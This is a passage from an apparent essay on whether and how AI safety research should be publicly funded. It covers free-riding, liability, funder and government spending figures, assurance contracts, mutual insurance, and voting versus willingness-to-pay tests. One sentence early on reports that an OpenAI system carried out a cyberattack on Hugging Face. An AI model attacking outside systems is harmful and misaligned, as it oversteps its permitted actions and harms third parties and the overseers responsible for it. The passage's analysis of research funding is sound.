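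AI developers have similar reasons to fear a serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a congressman cited the attack that same week as a reason to strengthen government testing. However, the industry's reputation is a public good among its members. Each developer benefits when the others are careful, so each has a reason to free-ride.

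### Where developers' reasons run out

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with 20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing 100 billion in damage. The expected damage is 1 billion, but the developer can lose at most 20 billion, so its expected loss is 200 million. A precaution that halves the risk reduces the expected damage by 500 million but the developer's expected loss by only 100 million. If the precaution costs 300 million, the developer has no financial reason to take it.

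Trout concluded in 2025 that the largest technology companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, but that many AI start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Several of those start-ups have since grown much larger, so more of them could now pay. He thinks other distortions matter at least as much as limited assets. He asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If they wouldn't, something besides limited assets must be driving them.

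His main candidate is the race for market share. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. In principle, such a race could also increase safety research if safety attracts customers. But preventing a rare catastrophe attracts few customers in the short term, and a start-up that falls behind its competitors may lose its investors long before any catastrophe occurs.

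Spillovers and fixed costs weaken the incentive further, since one company bears the whole cost of research that its competitors can also use. Suppose a programme costs 200 million and would save each of five developers 60 million in future accident costs. Together they would save 300 million, so the programme is worth having, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose 140 million.

Trout argues that this problem is worst for exploratory research, and that much AI safety research is exploratory. Some specialists doubt that refining current methods will be enough for more capable systems, and several branches of the field are only a few years old, including AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be trying to cause harm. Trout expects an undersupply of exploratory research and says that public grants "remain essential".

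The reasoning is sound, but the direct evidence for it is weaker. Economists have found that spillovers are common for intangible assets such as algorithms, and Trout applies that finding to AI safety without measuring the spillovers there. He cites press reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman systems, as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority than it did. That supports the idea of a shortfall, but a government couldn't use it to work out how much to spend.

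### Who pays now

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source. A single foundation gave about four times as much in 2025. Part of the difference is growth, but much of it is probably because the two figures count different things.

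Philanthropic spending is the easiest to trace. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, lists these as the largest funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
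| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

These six add up to $535 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. The forecasts are especially uncertain. The bulletin forecast Longview's total by doubling the amount for the first half of the year. It based its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, on $130 million of grants already announced and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes.

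The figures also cover much more than research. Transformer, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calculated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The $400 million for 2025 includes all the public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. The choice of figure can therefore make alignment research look starved or AI safety look well funded.

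Even so, private giving on this scale is far from what we would see if everyone free-rode. It is more like the case where Bob values the radio station so highly that he pays for it alone. Coefficient Giving supplied three quarters of the 2025 total in the table, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The field's income could therefore fall sharply if they cut their giving.

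Government spending is spread over programmes with different purposes:

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million in its first round, partly private money | Grants for alignment research |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million, announced in 2024 | Research towards AI with mathematical safety guarantees |
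| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing and standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, announced in 2024 | Research and testing |

Britain spends the most on a specialised institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in 2026 that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised the UK institute the additional £120 million. That money is part of £415 million for AI security, but most of the rest goes to a biosecurity programme and to cyber defence. Those projects use AI to detect diseases or find weaknesses in computer networks, and are mostly not research on making AI itself safe. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports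 that the Budget also gave £40 million to a unit that will investigate incidents in which AI agents act out of control.

The Alignment Project comes closest to the research grants at issue here. The AI Security Institute divided the first round among more than 60 projects, with grants capped at £1 million and averaging about £450,000. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists companies, charities and agencies of the British, Canadian and Australian governments among the backers. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quotes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, calling alignment "under-resourced" when the fund opened. He is well placed to know, but his institute runs the fund.

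The American centre, known as CAISI, received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Unpublished assessments may still help the government, but outside researchers and foreign regulators cannot use them.

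The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, is a much larger body. The bill described in FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* would set its fiscal 2026 budget at $8.8 billion. That sum covers everything from astronomy to science teaching, so finding the share that goes to AI safety would require going through the grants and deciding which ones count. European Union spending is hard to measure for the same reason, because the EU funds relevant work through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, as well as through the AI Office that enforces its AI law.

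Company spending is the largest gap in the accounts, partly because developers can label ordinary product work as safety research. Gifts in kind are also hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in support, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that this consists of resources and services, such as credits for using their models, rather than cash. Such credits can be worth far more to the laboratory than they cost the company.

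Companies also benefit from government spending. According to Transformer, recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found in their models. In *Budget Bytes*, techUK, a trade body for technology companies, welcomed the £120 million and mentioned that it had asked for more funding for the institute. If companies value the testing, they might pay for some of it, but they would be less willing to pay an outsider to publish results that could delay a product.

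### Which research is neglected?

Total spending can rise quickly while particular kinds of research go short. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. The specialists used a scale from 1 to 5 for two statements. One was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant progress. These areas came out on top when the two average scores were multiplied:

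| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Progress from $10 million (number of raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
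| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take part in their survey, but only 53 did, and most of the scores in the table are the opinions of three or four people. Many of those invited had written leading papers in the areas they rated, so they know the subject well but also have a reason to think well of it. The survey ended in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in philanthropy.

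It also did not cover how much money each area already had. An area can be important, easy to advance and already well funded, so showing neglect would require comparing the ratings with a record of spending, and nobody has a complete one. O'Brien and colleagues call work such as independent tests for dangerous abilities "undercapitalized relative to risk", but that is their own judgement.

Economic theory suggests that, without public money, independent tests of whether AI models can help build biological weapons are more likely to be underfunded than research on monitoring AI agents. Businesses that use agents want to monitor them, so developers can expect customers to pay for part of that research. Few customers will pay for the weapons tests, and a developer might prefer not to know that its new model could help build a biological weapon.

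The survey also identified eight areas that specialists thought important but too hard to advance with $10 million. Some concern the physical and digital security of AI systems, and others concern how models reason internally. These areas probably need larger programmes over many years, and fixed costs are a serious obstacle. However, companies have a private reason to pay for some of the security work, because protecting a model from theft also protects their own property.

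AI safety research may be short of skilled researchers as well as money. O'Brien and colleagues report such a shortage, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that government struggles to hire people who could easily earn more at private companies. If the number of qualified researchers is fixed for the next two years, a sudden increase in grants will partly raise their pay or move them between employers. In that case, training more researchers would do more good than funding more projects.

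### Assurance contracts

Some economists have looked for ways to pay for public goods without taxes. One is an assurance contract, which collects pledges and takes the money only if the total reaches a target. Crowdfunding websites work this way. Suppose Bob and Sally are each asked to pledge 75 towards their radio station, and the money is taken only if both pledge. If Sally pledges, Bob gains 25 by pledging and nothing by refusing, because there is no station without him. If she refuses, he pays nothing, so he doesn't risk paying alone.

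But pledging still takes some effort. If the paperwork costs Bob 1 and he expects Sally to refuse, he is better off not pledging. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short of the target. With a bonus of 5, Bob gains 4 by pledging if Sally refuses and 24 if she pledges, so he is better off pledging whether or not she does. The organiser has to risk some of her own money, since she owes the bonus if too few people pledge.

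This works only because the station needs both of them. Suppose a third listener, Tom, also values the station at 100, and two pledges of 75 are still enough. If Bob and Sally have pledged, Tom gets the full 100 without pledging. The organiser could require all three pledges, but then any one person could block the station by refusing. With millions of beneficiaries, almost nobody's pledge decides the outcome, so people can free-ride again. Another proposal, quadratic funding, matches small donations from a central pot. It belongs with the methods for finding out what people would pay.

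An assurance contract is more promising among a few developers. In the earlier example, a programme costing 200 million would save each of five developers 60 million. If each agreed to pay 40 million provided the other four did too, each would gain 20 million, and none could free-ride because one refusal would end the deal. One developer might still refuse if it thought the others needed the research more and would eventually pay without its help. The agreement would also account only for the five companies' savings and leave out any other benefit to the public.

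### Could liability, insurance or safety rules close the gap?

Instead of paying for research, a government could give developers a reason to fund it themselves, for example through stricter liability. This would help where victims can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay. It would do little about a catastrophe so large that no court or company survived it. Even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would ignore the savings its research brought to other developers when deciding how much research to fund.

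Compulsory insurance could deal with that last problem. Insurance usually makes people less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. But insurers can also inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. His critics can point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or that made only superficial checks.

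Trout proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through one mutual insurer they own together. In the example, that insurer would bear the losses of all five developers, so the research would save it the full 300 million and it would have good reason to pay 200 million for it. In effect, the law would force the developers into a joint research programme. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form without a mandate.

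The nuclear industry offers some support for the idea, but American plant operators already had liability insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout thinks this suggests that mutual insurers do better than ordinary ones, which is plausible but hard to establish from one industry. He also accepts that insurers won't pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. Some of the exploratory research he considers most at risk would therefore still need another funder.

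Unlike grants, safety rules can make every developer use a method, including the least careful one. Rules can also create a market for research, since a company that has to pass a test will pay to find a cheaper way of passing it. But it may also pay for ways to pass the test without becoming safer.

Rules also depend on research that developers have little reason to provide. Before a regulator can require a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, somebody has to design the test and check that it predicts real danger. A government could make developers pay for that work through a levy, but the research would still need a public budget. Liability, insurance and rules are least likely to replace grants for independent testing, the science behind standards, and methods that no current product uses.

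## Can popularity or majority willingness to pay justify public funding?

A funding gap matters only if people value the missing research at more than it would cost. Their valuations are hard to observe, so supporters of a project often point to something easier to find, such as a favourable poll. Four different claims are easily confused:

- People approve of the project.
- A majority would vote for it.
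- A majority would each pay their own share of its cost if everyone else did too (the majority test).
- Everyone's willingness to pay, added up, exceeds its cost (the aggregate test).

People can approve of a project without considering its cost. The same person can approve of a space telescope, a new hospital and lower taxes without having to choose between them.

A vote usually involves a price, but the voter may not pay it. Suppose five taxpayers vote on a project that costs 100 and is worth 1 to each of three of them and nothing to the other two. If the other two are taxed 50 each, the project wins three votes to two. If all five must each pay 20, it gets no votes. People may also vote for what they think is right, regardless of how much they would pay for it themselves.

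In the majority test, each person has a fixed price and says whether she would pay it if everyone else paid too. That last condition matters because someone who wouldn't donate 20 on her own may gladly pay 20 as part of a deal that raises 100.

### Three cases with five taxpayers

In each of these cases the project costs 100, and each of the five taxpayers would pay 20.

| What it is worth to each person | Total | Would pay 20 | Majority test | Aggregate test |
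|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 0, 0 | 75 | 3 of 5 | Passes | Fails |
| 15, 15, 15, 60, 60 | 165 | 2 of 5 | Fails | Passes |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 (a cinema ticket each) | 125 | 5 of 5 | Passes | Passes |

In the first case, three people gain 5 each and two lose 20 each, so the group as a whole loses 25. If the two losers paid each of the others 6 to drop the idea, they would lose 9 each instead of 20, and the other three would get 6 instead of 5. The vote gives the wrong result because it counts how many people gain and lose, but not how much.

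In the second case, three people would lose 5 each and two would gain 40 each, so the group votes down a project with a net benefit of 65. The project fails because all five would pay the same share. If the three pay 10 each and the two pay 35 each, the project still raises 100, everyone gains, and the vote is unanimous. How the cost is divided can therefore change the result of the majority test, but not that of the aggregate test.

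The aggregate test shares this weakness, because it can approve the project even when nobody adjusts the shares. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this is little consolation to the losers unless somebody actually compensates them.

The cinema tickets pass both tests, but the government has no reason to buy them, because each person can pay 20 at the box office and gain 5. Public purchase would at best produce the same result, and it could easily do worse. If one of the five dislikes the film and values a ticket at only 10, the five tickets are worth 110 to the group. Buying all five still passes both tests and leaves the group 10 better off. But if people buy their own tickets, only four do so, and the group is 20 better off.

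Now suppose the five are considering a streetlight instead, which also costs 100 and is worth 25 to each of them. The numbers are the same as for the tickets, so both tests give the same result. But none of the five will buy the streetlight alone, because the buyer would pay 100 for something worth only 25 to her. Distinguishing the streetlight from the tickets requires the earlier steps of checking whether the good is non-rival and non-excludable and whether it would be undersupplied.

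### When a majority vote gives the right answer

When everyone pays an equal share, a person gains from a project if she values it at more than the cost per head. The project wins a majority if the median valuation exceeds the cost per head, and it passes the aggregate test if the mean valuation does. The tests disagree in both cases above because the cost per head, 20, lies between the median and the mean, which are 25 and 15 in the first case and 15 and 33 in the second. The tests agree if the median and the mean are both above 20 or both below it.

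The same reasoning applies to a vote on how much of a good to supply. Suppose five voters want a public laboratory to run 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 safety tests a year, and each likes a number less the further it is from her favourite. A proposal for four tests will beat any other. The three voters who want four or fewer prefer it to seven, and the three who want four or more prefer it to two. This median voter result holds whether or not four is a sensible number.

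Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, compared the outcome of voting with the ideal output of what he called social goods. Each voter wants more of the good until the next unit is worth less to her than her share of its cost. A majority vote settles on the amount the median voter wants, but the efficient amount is where the average value voters place on the next unit equals the average share of its cost. If everyone pays the same share and valuations are spread symmetrically, the median valuation equals the average, and a majority vote produces the efficient amount.

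*Inefficiency of Majority Rule* (2003), a textbook chapter, points out that with equal taxes almost everybody except the median voter would still prefer a different amount, and some would prefer none. Many of these voters may be better off, though, than if the government supplied nothing. The chapter also argues that real valuations are unlikely to balance as neatly as the theorem requires, and that the same problem affects any fixed rule for sharing the tax.

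Unequal incomes are one reason for the imbalance. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (Bergstrom, 1981) shows that majority voting can miss the efficient amount even when everyone has the same tastes and pays the same tax. Suppose five people earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 350,000, and each would give up 0.1% of their income for a project. The project is worth 20, 30, 40, 60 and 350 to them, or 500 in total. If it costs 250 and they split the cost equally, each pays 50, and the project loses by three votes to two although it is worth twice its cost. But if the tax is proportional to income, they pay 10, 15, 20, 30 and 175. Each person then pays half of what the project is worth to them, so all five vote for it.

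A government can apply that remedy without asking people what the project is worth to them. In the 1979 version of his paper, Bergstrom proposed combining majority voting with tax rates based on income and other characteristics officials can observe. This works only to the extent that those characteristics predict what people want, and two people with the same salary may differ greatly in how much they worry about AI.

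### Whose money counts

The last example also shows a problem with adding up willingness to pay. If the project costs 400, it still passes the aggregate test, but only because of the richest person. With equal shares of 80, the other four would pay a total of 320 for something worth 150 to them, a loss of 170, while the richest person would gain 270. The project passes because that gain is larger than the others' combined loss.

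Economists have long known that people's willingness to pay depends on how income is distributed. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Bowen added up people's valuations "assuming a correct distribution of income". Musgrave similarly divided government into branches, one of which would decide which public goods to supply on the assumption that another had already distributed income properly.

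It is hard to decide how much of a public good to fund without also deciding who should have the money, because there may be no single efficient amount until that is settled. In an example from Bergstrom, Claude and Dorothy have 100 to divide between their own spending and a public good that costs 1 per unit, and Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does. The efficient amount is 60 units if they have equal sums left to spend on themselves, close to 67 if nearly all the private spending goes to Claude, and close to 50 if nearly all of it goes to Dorothy.

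The simplest version of the aggregate test also assumes that collecting taxes does no economic damage, an assumption that *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993) makes explicit. If raising 100 in tax costs the economy 120 because people work less or spend effort avoiding the tax, a project that needs that 100 and is worth 110 should fail.

### Asking for everyone's consent

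In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the tax to pay for it, and that approval require close to unanimity. Under this rule, the project worth 25 to each of three people and nothing to the other two could never pass unanimously, because any way of raising 100 would charge somebody more than the project is worth to her. The one worth 15 to each of three people and 60 to each of the other two could pass if someone proposed charging the three 10 each and the two 35 each. If people bargain honestly, the same projects therefore pass under unanimity as under the aggregate test, and nobody loses.

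People have good reason not to bargain honestly. In that second case, one of the two people who value the project at 60 could threaten to veto it unless she pays nothing. The other four value it at 105 in total, so they could cover the full cost of 100 and still gain 5. If the other person who values it at 60 makes the same threat, the project fails. Someone might also block every proposal on principle, and finding shares that everyone can accept takes time.

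Wicksell settled for near-unanimity partly to limit this power to hold out, but any rule weaker than unanimity gives up some of the protection unanimity provides. If four votes out of five are enough, a project that costs five people 20 each will pass when it is worth 21 to each of four of them and nothing to the fifth, even though it costs 100 in total and is worth only 84.

Erik Lindahl proposed taxing each person according to her benefit. In the earlier radio example, each extra hour of broadcasting costs 15. At the best number of hours, Bob would pay up to 8 for one more hour and Sally up to 7, so a Lindahl tax charges Bob 8 per hour and Sally 7. Both then want the same number of hours and don't need a vote to settle it. If each paid 7.50 per hour instead, Bob would want more hours and Sally fewer.

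The difficulty is again that both have a reason to understate what an hour is worth to them. Bergstrom called his income-based compromise a "pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium" because it needs much less of this private information.

Even if the government knows exactly how much each person benefits, a Lindahl tax can leave someone worse off than before if a rich donor was already paying. Suppose that the station is worth 160 to Bob, who pays the full 150 for it himself, and 100 to Sally, who listens free. Taxes in proportion to benefit would charge Bob about 92 and Sally about 58. Sally's gain would fall from 100 to 42, and she would get no extra broadcasting. When there are many contributors, switching from voluntary payments to benefit taxes probably helps everyone, because it greatly increases the supply. But extreme inequality can leave people like Sally worse off after the switch, and a few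 very rich donors pay for much of AI safety research.

### Moral public goods

People also pay for things they will never use. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it. He thought that people might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did". Social pressure might be enough to make everyone contribute in small communities, but this would be much harder in large, impersonal ones. Although Friedman was one of the best-known opponents of big government, he accepted this argument as a justification for public action against poverty.

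Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Its examples include poverty relief, animal welfare, scientific inquiry and reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). These goods have the usual free-rider problem.

The term comes from Paul Christiano, whose essay *Moral public goods* illustrates it with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares only a millionth as much about each peasant as about himself. If he gives away a coin, the good it does is worth only a hundredth of a coin to him, so he keeps it. If a law makes every noble give a coin,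 he still loses only one, but the peasants gain a thousand, which is worth ten coins to him. So he can refuse to donate and still vote for the tax without hypocrisy.

David Friedman, an economist and anarchist, argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do it without a politician's help. Christiano replies that compulsion makes a difference because each noble in his example is willing to give only if the others have to. One reader objected that people differ in their altruism, so if the average person is generous enough to support a tax, the most generous quarter may be able to cover the whole cost. Christiano answered that in a country with millions of taxpayers, supporting a tax takes far less altruism than giving alone. The objection is stronger for AI safety, where a handful of donors already give hundreds of millions of dollars.

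Voluntary pledges are unlikely to close the gap for the rest of the population. Forethought modelled an assurance contract in which each person pays $1 if at least 90% of the population signs. In one version with 100 million people, each signer would receive $900 worth of benefit if the contract succeeded. The chance of reaching 90% was still 0.001%, because almost everyone could expect their own signature to make no difference.

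More basically, people may not want what the model assumes. Forethought concedes that many people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes, and rarely give more when they learn how much a dollar can achieve. Such people would not want to pay more just because others were paying too. Some may give mainly to feel or look generous, and a tax would do little for them. In either case, people's concern for a cause does not show that they would welcome a tax to fund it.

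### Does every popular cause become a public good?

If wanting something to exist counts as benefiting from it, then any cause with enough admirers is non-rival and non-excludable, and the definition of a public good excludes very little. For example, one citizen's pride in a huge statue of a national hero does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can charge her for being glad that it stands there. The same is true of a winning Olympic team, a Moon landing or harsher punishment for criminals.

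One reply is to accept this and let the aggregate test decide what gets funded. Being a public good is not enough to justify funding, and most causes will fail when people have to say what they would give up for them. But the test has to subtract what opponents would pay to avoid the good. Suppose the statue costs 100 and is worth 45 to each of three taxpayers, while the other two think the hero was a tyrant and would each pay 30 to avoid having it. The supporters' total of 135 exceeds the cost, but subtracting the opponents' 60 leaves 75, so the statue fails the test.

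Moral concern can also lead to double counting. Suppose a safety project costs 100 and protects only Bob and Sally, who would each pay 40 for their own protection. The benefits total 80, so the project isn't worth its cost. Each also says they would pay 15 to protect the other, which raises the total to 110. But if Bob cares about how well Sally's life goes, he should care about her tax bill as well as her safety. If they split the cost equally, she would pay 50 for protection worth 40 to her, so his concern for her gives him no reason to support the project. His 15 should count if he cares about her safety regardless of what it costs her. Concern for people who neither pay the tax nor have their own valuations counted, such as future generations, should also count.

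Another reply is to exclude some wishes altogether, such as a wish to see other people suffer. Forethought accepts that people could cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, and that this would be worse than spending the money on themselves. Economists sometimes call excluding such wishes "laundering" preferences. Whoever does the laundering may substitute their own preferences for the public's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

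In favor of a broad definition, the political philosopher Patten argues that relying on voluntary schemes creates a bias against ideas of the good life that require collective action. Someone who loves reading can buy books, but someone who longs for an unspoiled wilderness cannot buy one alone. Patten concludes that fairness sometimes gives states good reason to fund goods that not everyone values. This answers the complaint that moral public goods are a trick for getting hobbies funded, but it leaves open what the state may ask of taxpayers who object.

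These replies make the broad definition tolerable but much less informative. For an ordinary public good such as flood protection, an engineer can estimate how many homes it protects, which gives a rough check on what people say it is worth to them. The value of a purely moral public good depends entirely on people's wishes, so the evidence about those wishes has to be much better.

### Merit goods

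Some supporters of a project argue that people ought to want it, even if they don't. Musgrave coined the term "merit goods" in the 1950s for things that government supplies because it thinks people would otherwise consume too little of them. His examples included free school lunches and subsidised housing. Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay (2021) explain in *Merit goods* that these were not public goods, and that supplying them could go against the wishes of the people they were meant to help.

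The two ideas therefore justify public spending in opposite ways. Feeding hungry strangers can be a moral public good because taxpayers want them to eat, whereas school milk is a merit good if the government thinks children should drink more of it than their families would buy. A programme can be both, and Musgrave recognised that the categories overlapped in education.

Musgrave's former student Charles McLure attacked the concept of merit goods in 1968, arguing that it had no place in a theory that judges policies by what individuals want. Musgrave, however, thought that merit-good policies needed the people's support, at least indirectly, so he was not defending rule by enlightened officials. In *Merit Goods* (2018), a dictionary entry first published in 1987, he acknowledges that the term has no generally agreed use and recommends it for cases where community values restrain individual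 choice.

In 1983, Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky offered a way to reconcile the two views. A person may have different preferences as a shopper and as a voter, and the voter's preferences may legitimately override the shopper's. For example, someone who buys cigarettes every day might vote to tax them. This gives a majority vote some authority of its own, since it may reveal what people want on reflection. But one ballot rarely decides an election, so a voter can support a noble cause without thinking much about her share of the cost.

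The distinction matters when someone argues that the public is too complacent about AI. If people undervalue safety research because they don't know the facts, one remedy is to inform them and see whether they change their minds. If they know the facts and still don't care, funding the research anyway requires a merit-good argument, because the government can't claim to be giving people what they already want.

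### The case for the majority test

The majority test has the advantage of counting every person equally, whereas the aggregate test gives more weight to people with more money. The majority test is also cheap to run, because a ballot or poll can consist of a single yes-or-no question about paying a stated price.

A yes-or-no vote with fixed cost shares also removes most reasons to lie. If each person's share is 20, someone who values the project at 25 does best to vote yes, and someone who values it at 15 does best to vote no. Neither can change her share by exaggerating. But if officials ask for exact values and add them up, the person who values it at 25 could say 1,000 to make sure the project passes. The economist Leif Johansen argued in 1977 that there was little evidence that people systematically misstate their preferences in elections.

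Repeated decisions may also even out some of the losses. A person who loses 20 on a streetlight may gain 50 from a flood barrier the next year. Majority rule could then leave nearly everyone better off over a lifetime, even if it is wrong about individual projects. This argument fails for anyone who is always in the minority. Politicians can also trade votes to pass several bad projects as a package.

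If more than half the people would pay an equal share of a project's cost, and the project harms nobody, its total value must be at least half its cost. In a large population, that value may be barely more than half the cost. The first of the three cases comes fairly close to this minimum, with a value of 75 and a cost of 100. A project that fails the majority test could be worth almost anything, because the minority may value it enormously.

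Asking whether people would pay twice their equal share would reveal more. If more than half would, and the project leaves nobody worse off, it must be worth more than it costs. With five taxpayers, three people willing to pay 40 each already bring the total to 120. This is still a simple yes-or-no vote, but the standard is demanding. The project worth 165 in the second case would fail because only two of the five would pay 40.

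### The four claims applied to AI safety research

Approval is the easiest of the four claims to establish for AI safety research, and the least useful. Hardly anyone wants AI systems to cause disasters, so poll respondents can say yes to "making AI safe" without giving anything up. The phrase also covers everything from preventing engineered pandemics to stopping a chatbot from giving wrong train times. Opinion polls need careful design before they can provide any evidence about the research's value.

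Anyone making a claim about how people would vote has to specify the tax. A levy on a few large AI companies might win easily because most voters would expect others to pay, just as three of the five taxpayers would vote for a project worth 1 to each of them if the other two paid for it. The levy may still be fair, since the companies create the risk, but winning such a vote would not show that the research is worth its cost.

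The majority test would be very easy to pass. The additional £120 million that the British government promised its AI Security Institute comes to about £1.70 per resident, and the American centre's $10 million budget comes to about three cents. Most people would probably pay that much for almost any serious attempt to prevent a catastrophe. But they might also pay it for asteroid defence, rare diseases and coastal erosion, and a thousand such causes at the British price would cost each resident £1,700. Asking people whether they would pay is more informative if they know what else they are being asked to pay for.

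The aggregate test might be more favorable to AI safety research than a majority vote if most people value the research a little and a few value it a great deal. Private giving suggests that valuations are this uneven, though it also reflects how rich the donors are. As with Bob's radio station, those donors already pay for part of what they want, so the sum should include only what everyone, including them, would give for research beyond what private money will fund anyway.

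The aggregate test should also count people who expect to lose from a programme. Some may believe that safety research will delay useful medicines or make dangerous systems more capable. Suppose that 60% of people would pay £3 for a programme and 40% would pay £5 to stop it. If it cost each person £1.70, a majority would still support it. But its average value is 0.6 × £3 − 0.4 × £5 = −£0.20 per person, so it would fail the aggregate test even if it cost nothing.

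Both Christiano and Forethought list existential risk mitigation among moral public goods, but it is also an ordinary public good. Someone might pay £2 a year to protect herself from dying in a catastrophe and another £1 for the sake of people not yet born. Both sums can count towards total willingness to pay, because future people pay none of today's taxes and cannot state a valuation of their own. If she would pay a further £1 for her neighbours' sake, including it could count the same benefit twice, because the neighbours' own valuations are already in the total.

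The moral part of her valuation is more speculative than the personal part, because it depends on how much weight she gives to people she will never meet and on whether she would really pay the pound. A case for funding is therefore stronger if it passes the aggregate test on people's concern for their own safety alone than if it also needs their concern for future generations.

Some AI safety work resembles the cinema tickets. If millions of people want a more reliable chatbot and would each pay £2 a month for it, the improvement can easily pass both tests, but the developer can charge them for it. Testing whether the same chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon is more like the streetlight.

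## How can we find out what people would pay?

People get a public good whether or not they pay for it, so researchers can't learn what it is worth to them by watching them buy it, as a baker can with bread. Researchers have to ask instead, and people's answers depend on what they think will happen as a result.

People have a reason to name a low figure if they will have to pay the amount they name, and a high one if somebody else will pay. They also exaggerate when the payment is hypothetical, even if they aren't doing so on purpose. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues compared stated with actual payments across 28 studies. The median stated payment was 35% above the actual one, and in some studies people said they would pay several times what they actually paid.

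*Contingent Valuation* (Johnston 2014) sets out two conditions for an honest answer. The answer must affect whether people get the good, but not how much the respondent pays if they get it. A vote on a fixed tax meets both conditions, but a yes or no shows only whether the good is worth more or less to the respondent than the tax.

Officials can get around this by asking everyone for the most they would pay before engineers have worked out the cost per head. If a majority name at least that cost, the project goes ahead and everyone pays the same amount. Someone who values the project at 25 does best to say 25. If she says 40 and the cost turns out to be 30, her answer could help approve a project that leaves her 5 worse off. If she says 10 and the cost is 20, it could help block one that would have left her 5 better off.

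Johnston tried this on 40 people at the University of Sydney. She told each of them privately what a project was worth to them, so she could compare their bids with the truth. People bid more truthfully under the voting methods than under voluntary contributions, although this was a small student experiment with preliminary results. The bids can also be added up, as the aggregate test requires. But if people learn that officials will decide by the total rather than by majority, they have a reason to exaggerate again.

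### Contingent valuation, step by step

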